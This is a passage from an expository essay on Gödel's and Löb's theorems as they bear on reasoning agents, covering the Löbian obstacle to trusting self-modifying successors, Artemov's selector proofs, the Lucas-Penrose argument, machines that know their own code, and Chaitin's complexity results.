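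Ahrenbach applies this to the logics that economists and computer scientists use. In S5, the usual logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true. In KD45, the usual logic of belief, an agent never believes both a statement and its negation. Agents in both logics have perfect introspection. If we add sentences like C, the agent in S5 knows every statement, and the agent in KD45 believes a contradiction.

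A defender of these logics can refuse to add such sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people understand them, and that game theory already uses self-referential sentences to define common knowledge, as in "p, and everybody knows this sentence". The second reply is weaker than the first, because the common-knowledge sentence asserts that everybody knows it, whereas C puts belief in C in the "if" part of a conditional. Logicians have added common knowledge to S5 without producing a contradiction, so a language can contain common-knowledge sentences without containing sentences like C.

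### Trusting a successor

In 2011, Paul Christiano described a dilemma these results create for an agent that can copy or modify itself. If the agent doesn't believe that its own beliefs reflect reality, it has no reason to make copies of itself or to spend longer thinking. If it does, it runs into Gödel's theorem.

His main example was the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In Christiano's version, the machine spends half its time going through pairs of new programs and candidate proofs that those programs would do better at the machine's task. When a proof checks out, the machine replaces itself with the new program. Suppose the new program is the old one with a faster proof checker, which seems like an obvious improvement. The new program will use its speed to find and make further changes that the old machine never examined. To show that all of those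 changes will be improvements, the old machine needs to know that what its axioms prove is true.

A simpler agent has the same problem. Suppose it controls the gate of a reservoir and opens the gate only after proving that this is safe. It could hand over to a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will open the gate only if it has proved that opening the gate is safe.
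2. The successor has my axioms, so in that case my axioms prove that opening the gate is safe.
3. Whatever my axioms prove is true, so opening the gate will be safe.

Step 3 is □p → p. By Löb's theorem, the agent can use this step only for statements it has already proved. It would therefore have to settle in advance whether opening the gate is safe for every water level and weather report the successor might face, which would leave little point in having a faster successor.

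Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. They called their subject "tiling" because an agent that builds a successor like itself resembles a tile repeated across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines the obstacle as the inability to trust a successor, where trust means having a formal proof that any conclusion the successor reaches will be true.

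The obstacle rules out one justification for building a successor, and there may be others. Christiano was careful about this. He wrote that his informal argument doesn't show that a Gödel machine will never improve itself, only that it would need some reason other than the intuitive one. Researchers have since found some. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes proof-based agents that can approve successors similar to themselves, provided that they can prove some basic facts about how well-behaved their environment is. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not go on to show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. Demski and his co-authors sketch basic results of that kind for agents that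 maximise expected utility. (Trusting oneself to a degree raises difficulties of its own, which come up later.)

### Ways round and what they cost

The most direct way to avoid the obstacle is to trust only reasoners with weaker axioms. If Alice has PA's axioms and also "if PA proves p, then p" for every p, she can trust a successor that uses PA alone. If she has only PA's axioms, she can still trust a successor that uses finitely many of them, such as the first million, because for any such set and each statement p, PA proves "if these axioms prove p, then p".

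Each successor is then weaker than the one before. Yudkowsky compared the strength of the axioms to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens when a cell divides. Christiano considered starting with many extra axioms, first "PA is consistent", then "PA with that axiom is consistent", and so on. He thought the added complexity was a minor problem. His main objection was that people seem able to think about changing themselves without using up a limited supply of axioms, so an agent built like this would lack an ability that we have.

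Solomon Feferman kept PA as it is and changed the formula for provability. With PA's axioms listed in order, an axiom is called safe if no contradiction follows from it and the axioms before it. Prov\*(⌜p⌝) is the statement that p follows from safe axioms. If PA is consistent, all its axioms are safe, so Prov\* and Prov are true of exactly the same sentences. And PA can prove that no contradiction follows from safe axioms, because a proof of a contradiction would use finitely many of them, and the last one in the order would not have been safe.

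Feferman published this result in 1960. It is consistent with Gödel's theorem because Prov\* satisfies conditions 1 and 2 but not condition 3, so Löb's proof fails at line 6. PA can't prove that Prov\* and Prov agree, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. Prov, rather than Prov\*, describes the reservoir agent's successor, because the successor will act on anything it proves from its axioms without first establishing that those axioms are safe.

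Dan Willard developed theories that prove their own consistency, in a fairly ordinary sense, by weakening the arithmetic. His theories have subtraction and division as basic operations. They can express "x times y is z", but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. Without that fact, a theory can express statements about its own proofs but can't carry out the diagonal construction. Willard could then add the theory's consistency as an axiom, for a style of proof called analytic tableaux, and show that the result is consistent if ordinary arithmetic is. Such theories can contain strong theorems, but a reasoner that vouches for itself this way can't accept the seven modest assumptions to which PA adds induction, because they imply that any two numbers have a product.

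Ahrenbach gives up introspection instead. In his two logics, an agent's beliefs are consistent, but it can believe p without believing that it believes p, so condition 3 fails. In its place, he restricts what the agent may believe. In the stronger logic, the agent believes p only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know p, and in the weaker one, only if it doesn't know that it fails to know p. He proves that Löb's theorem can't be derived in either logic, and calls them "Löb-safe".

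Both logics still keep Montague's two rules, that what the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Adding the sentence "I don't know this sentence" therefore produces a contradiction in a few lines, and Ahrenbach himself insists that a realistic logic must allow such sentences. This particular argument doesn't apply to the agent's beliefs, because they needn't be true. But Alice can't use Ahrenbach's remedy, because any reasoner that believes exactly the theorems of a system containing PA satisfies condition 3.

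### Consistency one case at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov accepts Gödel's proof but disputes the usual interpretation of it. The sentence that PA can't prove is the single generalisation that, for every number x, x is not the code of a proof of ⊥. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) argues that this formula distorts the original idea of consistency, which should instead be represented by an infinite series of statements, "0 is not the code of a proof of ⊥", "1 is not the code of a proof of ⊥", and so on. Artemov claims that PA can prove this series, and that this partly vindicates David Hilbert's programme of proving the consistency of mathematics by elementary means.

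If PA is consistent, it can prove every statement in the series by checking the number in question. Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) requires more than a separate proof of each statement. It defines a proof of a series φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on as a pair consisting of a selector, which is a program that takes a number n and outputs a proof of φ(n), and a proof in PA that the selector always succeeds. Both parts are finite, and a program can check whether a given pair qualifies.

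This definition is surprisingly easy to meet. The selector checks whether n is the code of a proof of ⊥. If it isn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof that it isn't. If it is, the selector adds one line to that proof, "n is not the code of a proof of ⊥", which follows because everything follows from a contradiction. Either way the output is a proof of the right statement, and PA can prove this without proving which case holds.

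But the same selector works for Carol, the consistent reasoner whose axioms include "Bob halts" and who has an ordinary proof that she is inconsistent. It also works for reasoners that are inconsistent. So meeting the definition is no evidence that a reasoner is consistent. Artemov could require a more informative selector, but his argument would then depend on that extra requirement.

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that the notion isn't trivial, since a system can prove every statement in a series without having a selector proof of the series. The paper also finds a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme, and suggests that selector proofs may be useful for showing that one system is consistent if another is. For example, suppose PA has a selector proof that some system S is consistent, but S is in fact inconsistent. Then some number codes a proof of ⊥ in S. PA can verify this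 by checking, but the selector also provides a PA proof that the number does not code such a proof, so PA is inconsistent as well.

There is little dispute about the mathematics. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), which defends selector proofs, states that they add no new theorems to PA and that Gödel's consistency sentence remains unprovable. It also points out that much reasoning about formal systems already has this case-by-case form. The remaining disagreement is over which result should be called "PA proves its own consistency". Giving that name to the selector result would not help the reservoir agent. Before handing over, the agent needs to conclude that no proof its successor finds will mislead it, and a selector gives it only a separate proof for each case.

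### Two recent arguments about intelligent systems

Gödel's second theorem concerns one reasoner and one sentence. Two recent papers draw conclusions about what intelligent systems in general can verify about themselves, but those conclusions depend mostly on premises other than the theorem.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying system will stay safe. He relies mainly on Rice's theorem, by which no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs compute, if some programs have that property and others lack it. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that it turns the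 program that never gives any output, which he counts as unsafe, into another unsafe program. It follows from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether one step of modification leaves its safety status unchanged.

That result is correct, but it is about a method that has to work for every program. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can certify a single fixed, finite structure. He nevertheless concludes that certifying a system's safety into the future is possible only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes. This doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Call a program safe if it gives an answer on every input, which is a property he uses himself. Let the modification rule be:

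- Run the old program on input 0.
- If the answer is 0, the new program never gives any output.
- If the answer is some other number, the new program gives the old program's answers plus 1.
- If there is no answer, the new program gives none either.

This rule meets his assumptions. It ruins the program that always answers 0 and leaves the program that never answers unchanged. If we start with the program that always answers 1, its first successor always answers 2, the next always answers 3, and so on. The system never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that it will always be safe. The example is far too simple to suggest that anyone could certify a powerful AI system, but it shows that we can sometimes prove something about one program even though no method works for all programs.

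The paper also considers having one AI system supervise another, and concludes that no one can certify any level in a tower of supervisors. That argument assumes that each supervisor modifies itself by a rule of the same disruptive kind, and so has the same gap. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem doesn't apply if designers limit a system to a small set of modifications, though he thinks this sacrifices generality.

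Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's theorems with chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so imperfect measurements of the starting point limit how far ahead anyone can predict. Ganguly argues that an agent can't compute how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. His proposition covers "arbitrary deterministic environments" that are chaotic, and his proof sketch appeals to the fact that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts (the halting problem).

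The forecast horizon can be easy to calculate for a particular chaotic system. One such system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops any whole-number part. While an error is small, it also doubles at each step. If the forecaster's measurement is off by one millionth and she will tolerate an error of one tenth, her forecast is good for 16 steps, because the error is about 0.066 at step 16 and about 0.131 at step 17. Ganguly's formula for the horizon gives the same answer using only the growth rate of the error, the initial error, the tolerance and a constant. The formula also limits how many steps the agent would have to examine, so it needn't simulate the system forever. An impossibility result therefore has to come from requiring one method that works in every environment, including those whose growth rates the agent cannot calculate.

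Near the end of his proof sketch, Ganguly uses the second incompleteness theorem to argue that because a consistent agent can't prove its own consistency, nothing guarantees that it can verify statements about its simulations at all future times. But the theorem has no bearing on such a statement unless the agent's consistency can be derived from it, and he doesn't give that derivation. A consistent reasoner with PA's axioms can prove many statements about all future times, including that a program caught in a simple loop will never halt.

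## Whether a machine can know which machine it is

Dan can prove that Bob never halts because one of his axioms is that Alice is consistent. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a human mind can be in Dan's position with respect to any machine, and that the mind is therefore not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that if he is right, the influential theory that the mind is a computer is false. The argument has a gap, because it requires the mind to know that the machine is consistent. Attempts to fill the gap led logicians to exact results about what a machine can know about itself.

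### Lucas's argument

*Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) treats a machine as a physical version of a formal system and presents its argument as a game. A mechanist, who thinks that minds are machines, names a particular machine as a model of Lucas's mind. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a true sentence it can't prove, such as "Bob never halts", where Bob reads that machine's output. Lucas follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that the sentence is true, so he can do something the machine can't. The mechanist may add the missing sentences as axioms, as we did for Alice, but there will always be another sentence the machine can't prove.

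Alan Turing had objected that a victory like this is over only one machine, and that some other machine could answer the question. Lucas replied that he doesn't have to beat all machines at once. The mechanist claims that a single machine can do everything a mind can, and Lucas says he can find a fault in whichever machine the mechanist names.

This is a fair reply if Lucas can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the machine is consistent, Bob never halts, and the machine can prove this conditional too. Lucas acknowledged that he must also be able to say that the machine is consistent, and that there is no absolute proof of this. He claimed at most that the machine is consistent "provided we are".

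Lucas thought we have good reason to say that we are consistent. People contradict themselves by mistake, and they withdraw one of the two statements when they notice. He held that Gödel's second theorem is no obstacle, because a mind that isn't a machine can rely on informal arguments. But this assumes that the mind isn't a machine, which is what he set out to prove. And someone who is determined to remove every contradiction may still have one that nobody has found. Lucas mentions naive set theory, which was part of common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent.

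Even if Lucas is consistent, he needs to know that a particular program is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, asks what we should expect if some sound formal system F does capture our reasoning. We would be unable to prove that F is consistent, which wouldn't be surprising, since F might be as complex as a brain. A mechanist would therefore predict that Lucas can't prove the program consistent.

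Lucas also considered a machine that adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. He answered that such a machine still follows rules, so Gödel's method still works on it. That answer is inadequate, because Gödel's method needs a program that lists the machine's beliefs, and this machine might later withdraw any belief on the list. If PA is consistent, a machine like this can eventually settle every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting itself. It considers the sentences in order, accepts each one until it finds a contradiction with PA and its earlier choices, and then switches to the negation. But it will settle some sentences wrongly, and it can never be sure that its answer on a given sentence is final.

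### Penrose and trust in oneself

The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in *Shadows of the Mind*. He claimed that if F captured our reasoning, we could see that F is sound by examining its axioms and rules. Chalmers replied that a simulation of a brain would just take in a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". We could construct axioms and rules that give the same results, but the rules might be as hard to understand as the brain.

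Penrose had another argument that doesn't require anyone to examine F. It starts from trust in one's own reasoning:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all the mathematical reasoning I am capable of.
2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". We are supposing that this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
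5. But I have just worked out that if I am F, this sentence is true. F′ has all my reasoning and the axiom "I am F", so F′ can prove the sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers took the argument to show at most that I can't *know* that I am F. Penrose (1996) replied that the argument needs only the supposition "I am F".

Chalmers found this argument much harder to answer but concluded, after discussions with Daryl McCullough, that the contradiction comes from step 2. A reasoner that meets the three derivability conditions and believes in its own consistency will contradict itself, like the visitor to Smullyan's island. We derived these conditions for Alice from the fact that she is a program, but Chalmers assumes them as plausible principles about any reasoner that knows what it believes. His contradiction therefore also arises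 for minds that aren't machines, so it is no evidence that we aren't machines.

Penrose answered by limiting the reasoner's assertions to statements of the form "this program never halts". He imagined a believer that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true, which no program could do. This believer can privately think that all its assertions are true without contradiction. The sentence "I do not assert this sentence" causes no contradiction because it isn't a claim that some program never halts, so the believer never has to assert or deny it. Penrose concluded that trusting oneself is harmless under this restriction, and that the contradiction in his own argument must come from "I am F". Whether he was right depends on whether a machine can trust itself in the same way.

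### Knowing that one is some machine

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion from Gödel's theorems. I may be a machine, but if I am, I can't know both which machine I am and that this machine is sound. If I knew both, I could prove the machine's Gödel sentence. But I am that machine, and a sound machine can't prove its own Gödel sentence.

The logician William Reinhardt turned this into a question about a formal theory called epistemic arithmetic. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, sets the theory out. It adds to PA an operator K, where Kp means that the agent knows p, and four principles:

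- **E1.** The agent knows every logically valid statement.
- **E2.** If the agent knows "if p then q" and knows p, it knows q.
- **E3.** If the agent knows p, then p is true.
- **E4.** If the agent knows p, it knows that it knows p.

The agent also knows these four principles and the axioms of PA, including induction for formulas that contain K. Philosophers call E3 factivity. An agent that knows E3 knows that everything it knows is true. Penrose relied on this self-trust.

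If the agent is a machine, then for each property, some program prints exactly the numbers that the agent knows have that property. Reinhardt considered two ways the agent might know this about itself. In what follows, φ(x) means that x has the property, and Wₑ is the set of numbers that program e prints.

| What the agent knows | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Which program it is | ∃e K∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ) |
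| That it is some program | K∃e∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ) |

The only difference is whether "there is a program" comes before or after "the agent knows". A woman who hears footsteps upstairs knows that somebody is there, but there may be no particular person she knows is there.

Reinhardt showed that an agent that obeys epistemic arithmetic can't know which program it is. A short proof shows what this result depends on. A program is shy if it never prints its own number. Suppose that program e prints the numbers of exactly those programs that the agent knows to be shy, and that the agent knows this about e.

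1. If e printed its own number, the agent would know that e is shy.
2. What the agent knows is true, so e would be shy and would not print its own number. So e does not print its own number, which means that it is shy.
3. The agent can follow steps 1 and 2, so it knows that e is shy.
4. So e prints its own number, which contradicts step 2.

The agent has to know what e does to follow step 1, and it has to know E3 to follow step 2. If it lacks either piece of knowledge, it never reaches step 3, and there is no contradiction.

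Reinhardt conjectured that an agent could keep its knowledge of E3 if it knew that it was some program but not which one, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. Carlson's machine knows that everything it knows is true. It can work out that whichever program prints the numbers of the programs the machine knows to be shy must be shy too. But it doesn't know which program that is, so it never learns that this particular program is shy.

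Carlson's machine even knows that it is consistent, since "if I know that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is an instance of E3. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem, which is about an arithmetical sentence that describes a particular program. The machine can't know which such sentence describes it.

Carlson's proof uses deep results about infinite ordinals, the numbers that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes the difficulty to the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness, which is circular. The machine knows E3, so E3 is true only if everything the machine works out using E3 is also true.

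The theorem also counts against Penrose. Carlson's machine runs some program F, so "I am F" is true of it, as are all the principles of epistemic arithmetic, including its knowledge of E3. Truths can't contradict each other, so nobody can derive a contradiction from "I am F" and those principles alone. Penrose's argument must use something stronger, probably at step 3. To show that F′ is sound, I need F to capture what I know about statements that begin "if I am F", so the sentence "I am F" has to be partly about itself. Epistemic arithmetic has no such sentence, because K is an operator. If K were a predicate, the diagonal lemma would give self-referential sentences about knowledge, but Montague's paradox would then make Carlson's machine impossible too.

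### Knowing one's own code

Alexander constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is but doesn't know E3. For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms containing PA, E1, E2, E4 and "what I know is exactly what program n lists", together with the statement that the agent knows each of these. For every n, some program lists everything that follows from these axioms. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, based on the same trick that lets Bob refer to his own code, guarantees that for some n this list is the same as the one program n produces.

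For that n, let the machine know exactly what follows from the axioms. The axiom about program n is then true. Alexander checks that the other axioms are also true, so the machine knows only truths. It therefore satisfies E3 (factivity), but E3 isn't one of its axioms and the machine doesn't know E3. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a similar construction, which also leaves factivity out of the axioms.

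| | Carlson's machine | Alexander's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Knows PA, E1, E2 and E4 | Yes | Yes |
| Knows only truths | Yes | Yes |
| Knows that it knows only truths | Yes | No |
| Knows that it is some machine | Yes | Yes |
| Knows which machine it is | No | Yes |

Only the third and fifth rows differ, but the difference in the third is a serious loss. A machine that knows its own code can translate "I know p" into a statement of arithmetic about a particular program. Löb's theorem then applies to its knowledge, so it doesn't know that it is consistent, as Carlson's machine does. Alice is in the same position, because we built Prov from her own axioms.

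In his dissertation, Alexander extended the result to families of machines. They can all know one another's codes, and each can know that the machines below it in some ordering are truthful, as long as the ordering has no infinite descending chain. If it has one, no such family exists, at least when the machines know some basic facts about the ordinals that a program can describe. The reservoir agent and its successors would need such a chain if each were to know that the next is truthful, without end.

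### Schwarz's paradox

In the 2025 blog post *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz objects that Lucas takes for granted that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge. He uses the sentence behind Montague's paradox, N, which is equivalent to "I don't know N". Montague assumed that the agent knows everything the theory proves, but Schwarz needs to assume only that I can learn N by following its proof, which uses PA's axioms and the principle that whatever I know is true.

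He thinks the easiest way out of the paradox is to deny that I can learn N like this. But Lucas's argument assumes essentially that I can, since Lucas claims to know a Gödel sentence by following Gödel's reasoning. A defender of Lucas could answer that "Bob never halts" is about a program and doesn't mention knowledge, but Lucas also needs to know that the system is consistent, and when the system is supposed to be his own mind, that is a claim about his own beliefs.

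In April 2026 a commenter on the post suggested that the paradox may have little to do with knowledge. If we replace "I know p" with "p is true and the sky is blue", the same reasoning proves that the sky isn't blue, so the problem may be in how we reason about truth, as in the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Schwarz agreed that paradoxes about knowledge are less surprising because knowledge implies truth, and said this was partly why he was interested in belief.

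Schwarz's argument about belief doesn't assume that my beliefs are true. It considers the set of everything that PA can derive from my mathematical beliefs. If I believe that I hold each of those beliefs, then this set can't include the arithmetical statement of its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Schwarz inferred that I can't consistently believe that my mathematical beliefs are consistent, even if I am not a machine. The commenter objected that someone whose only mathematical belief is "0 = 0" could think her mathematical beliefs consistent in the ordinary sense without believing the complicated formula that expresses this in arithmetic. Schwarz granted that his argument has this gap, but he still suspects that there is a real paradox.

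### Agents that make mistakes

Carlson's and Alexander's machines know only truths, but people make mistakes. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, explains a theorem from 2006 that allows for mistakes. His agent is any function from numbers to numbers, where the inputs encode questions and the outputs encode answers, with or without attempted proofs. The agent need not be a program, and it can give infinitely many wrong answers. It examines a program S that is meant to determine whether other programs halt, though S can also be wrong or give no answer.

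By the theorem, if the agent can correctly prove certain facts about S, it can also correctly prove that S lacks the agent's ability to settle halting questions. For every program P, the agent must be able to prove whether S gives a wrong answer about P. It must also be able to prove which answer S gives, whenever a proof of this exists, and that all of S's outputs are answers to the questions asked.

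The proof uses a program S′ that runs S on S′ itself and does the opposite of what S predicts. If S never answers, S′ runs for ever. There are two cases:

- **S answers.** The answer is wrong. The agent can prove which answer S gave and that it is wrong, so it can prove the opposite.
- **S doesn't answer.** The agent can prove that S gives no wrong answer about S′. Any answer would be wrong, so S gives none, and S′ never halts.

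In both cases the agent settles a question that S gets wrong or leaves open. That is impossible if S gives exactly the same answers as the agent. So the agent can't correctly prove all the required facts about such an S, whether or not the agent realises that S is a copy of itself.

Charlesworth also argues that an agent cannot fully understand itself if what he calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth, is true. According to the thesis, fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. If no program simulates the agent, the thesis rules out full self-understanding, and if one does, the theorem rules it out. Charlesworth takes no position on the thesis, which sets a very demanding standard. Fully understanding a thunderstorm, for example, would require being able to reason about a program that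 accurately simulates it.

The theorem lets the agent be wrong about other programs but requires it to be right about S, which can be very hard. If S always answers "never halts", then proving for every P whether S is wrong would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The proof needs these facts only for S′, and Charlesworth notes that the requirements could be greatly reduced. But suppose S answers only when it finds a proof in some formal system. To show that S gives no wrong answer about S′, the agent has to show that S will never find a proof either way, and the natural way to do that is to assume that the system is consistent.

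## Chaitin's theorem on unprovable statements about complexity

The unprovable statements so far have been about the reasoner that can't prove them, or about a program that reads its list of beliefs. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found more ordinary-looking ones, each stating that no short program prints a certain string of 0s and 1s. This is true of almost every long string. But for each consistent formal reasoner whose beliefs include PA, there is a number L such that the reasoner never believes of any particular string that printing it takes a program longer than L bits.

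### The shortest program for a string

Liu (2018), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, compares the results of tossing three coins 15 times each:

- 111111111111111
- 111111100000000
- 100110110001010

We can describe the first string as "1 fifteen times" and the second as "1 seven times, then 0 eight times". For the third, we seem to have no better option than reading it out. Kolmogorov complexity makes this difference precise. For a fixed programming language, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops.

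Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever x is, because a program in one language will run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it. This is a small correction for a string of a million digits, but for Liu's 15 digits the interpreter could be much longer than the rest of the program.

K(x) is never much more than the length of x, because a program can simply contain x and print it. It can be far less, since a short loop prints a million 1s. But simple counting shows that strings with much shorter programs are rare. A program is itself a string of bits, so the number of programs with fewer than m − k bits is at most

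1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−k−1) = 2^(m−k) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, and there are 2^m strings of length m. So fewer than one in 2^k of them has complexity below m − k. For example, if k is 10, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

### The search program

Alice can easily prove that a string has low complexity. If a 500-bit program prints x, she can write out its run, which proves that K(x) is at most 500. To prove that K(x) is greater than 500, she has to show that no program of up to 500 bits prints x. Some of those programs never halt, and she can't establish that just by running them, however long she waits.

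Chaitin's proof uses a program that reads Alice's list, much as Bob does. It looks for a line of the form "K(x) > L", where L is a target number written into the program. If it finds one, it prints the string x from that line and stops.

Suppose the instructions for listing Alice's beliefs and recognising such a line take 10,000 bits, and the target is 10,100, which has 14 binary digits. If each digit comes with an extra bit to show whether another digit follows, the target takes 28 bits to write, and the whole program takes 10,028 bits.

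1. Suppose Alice proves "K(x) > 10,100" for at least one string.
2. The search program finds the first such line on her list and prints the string in it, which we can call x.
3. A program of 10,028 bits has now printed x, so K(x) is at most 10,028.
4. PA proves every true report of a finite run, so Alice proves this too. She has proved that K(x) is above 10,100 and also that it is at most 10,028, which is a contradiction.

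So if Alice is consistent, she never proves "K(x) > 10,100" for any x. For another reasoner, the 10,000 bits might be 3,000 or a million, but the same proof works. Doubling the target adds only two bits to the program, so some target is always larger than the program that contains it.

Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, present the proof as a formal version of Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words" has ten words, and it seems to define that integer. Chaitin replaced the vague word "definable" with "printed by a program". As *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) points out, his program also looks for the first string that Alice *proves* to be complex, rather than the smallest string that *is* complex. The contradiction then disappears, and the search never ends.

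Liu explains where Alice gets stuck if she tries to check every short program. One fairly short program searches her list for a contradiction. If she is consistent, this program never halts, but by Gödel's second theorem she can't prove that it never halts. So she can't finish the check by proving that every program still running will run for ever.

### Near-certainty without proof

Now toss a fair coin 10,121 times and write down the result as a string x. There are fewer than 2^10,101 programs with at most 10,100 bits, so the probability that one of them prints x is less than

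2^10,101 / 2^10,121 = 1/2^20 = 1/1,048,576.

The probability that K(x) is above 10,100 is therefore greater than 0.999999. But whatever string the coin produces, a consistent Alice will never prove that its complexity is above 10,100.

Alice can use the counting argument to prove that more than 99.9999 per cent of the strings of this length have complexity above 10,100, but she can't prove it of any particular string. Still, if a coherent reasoner is certain of PA, its credences in "K(x) > 10,100" must average more than 0.999999 across all strings x of this length.

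Bob gave Dan, an onlooker who believes that Alice is consistent, an example of a truth that she can't prove. Dan can learn from Chaitin's proof that there are a vast number of such truths about complexity, but the proof doesn't include an example.

We can still add one of these statements to Alice's axioms. If we toss the coin to produce a string x and give her "K(x) > 10,100", the new axiom is almost certainly true. The search program for the new Alice has to contain this axiom, and therefore x, so it is about 10,121 bits longer. The new limit is a little over 20,000.

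### The halting probability

Chaitin's other well-known result concerns a number called Omega, or Ω. It is defined for a programming language in which no program is the beginning of a longer one, so that a computer can tell where a program ends. If you write a program in this language by tossing a coin for each bit, Ω is the probability that you eventually complete a program and that it halts when run. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 1/2^n, so Ω is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt.

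For example, suppose a toy language has only the programs 0, 10 and 11, and that 0 and 11 halt but 10 runs forever. Then Ω is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, or 0.11 in binary. A real language has infinitely many programs. In *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, Salehi (2023) objects to the usual name "halting probability" because no infinite discrete probability distribution over programs gives Ω as the chance of drawing one that halts. Ω is a probability over endless series of coin tosses, some of which never complete a program.

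The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt:

1. Run all programs side by side. Whenever one halts, add its probability to a running total.
2. Wait until the total reaches the number given by the first n digits of Ω. What remains of Ω is then less than 1/2^n.
3. If another program of n bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 1/2^n and take the total above Ω. So no such program will halt.

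We then know everything that programs of up to n bits print, so we can print a string that isn't among their outputs. This string has complexity above n, but we produced it from just the n digits and a fixed set of instructions. Any program that prints those digits can therefore be shorter than n bits by at most a fixed number of bits, however large n is.

Suppose that Alice is sound and settles infinitely many digits of Ω, perhaps with gaps between them. A program could read her list until it had collected a million digits, and we would only have to supply the digits in the gaps. That would save about a million bits, minus the 10,000 or so needed to read her list. By waiting for more digits, we could make the saving as large as we liked, which is impossible. So Alice settles only finitely many digits of Ω.

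In *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, Chaitin argues that the digits of Ω don't follow from any principles simpler than they are, and that mathematics therefore looks much more like an empirical science. In a mailing-list post on Chaitin's work, Raatikainen objected to the related claim that such facts are "true for no reason". He pointed out that many simple theorems follow only from axioms more complex than they are, and thought it preposterous to say that those theorems are true for no reason.

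Ω is also not as far out of reach as Chaitin's descriptions suggest. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, points out that a program can guess each digit and keep revising its guess until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has made its last revision. He also considers PA with every true statement of the form "this program never halts" added as an axiom. No program can list those axioms, but the resulting theory determines every digit of Ω. The theory still can't prove a fairly natural theorem of combinatorics that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published in 1977.

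### Ten pounds of axioms

Chaitin (1982), in *Godel's Theorem and Information*, argued that a theorem can't be derived from a set of axioms that contains less information than the theorem does. He wanted to be able to say that "ten pounds of axioms" will never yield "a twenty-pound theorem". If that were right, incompleteness would follow naturally from the limited information in any set of axioms.

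If we measure information by Kolmogorov complexity, the claim is false. If we toss a coin a million times and read the result as a binary number n, the sentence "n = n" almost certainly has a complexity close to a million. PA proves this sentence in one line, even though a much shorter program can list PA's axioms. In a history of the dispute, Salehi credits Don Fallis with the general argument in 1996. A formal system has infinitely many theorems, but only finitely many sentences are no more complex than the system, so infinitely many of its theorems are more complex than it is.

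Salehi also reports that Chaitin had conceded the point by 1992. Chaitin then restated the principle to say that axioms of complexity N can't yield a theorem asserting that *a specific object* has complexity much greater than N. Salehi objects that this merely repeats the incompleteness theorem. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, traces the original mistake to confusing the complexity of the axioms as pieces of text with the complexity that a theorem ascribes to something else. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, still list the original idea as a conjecture.

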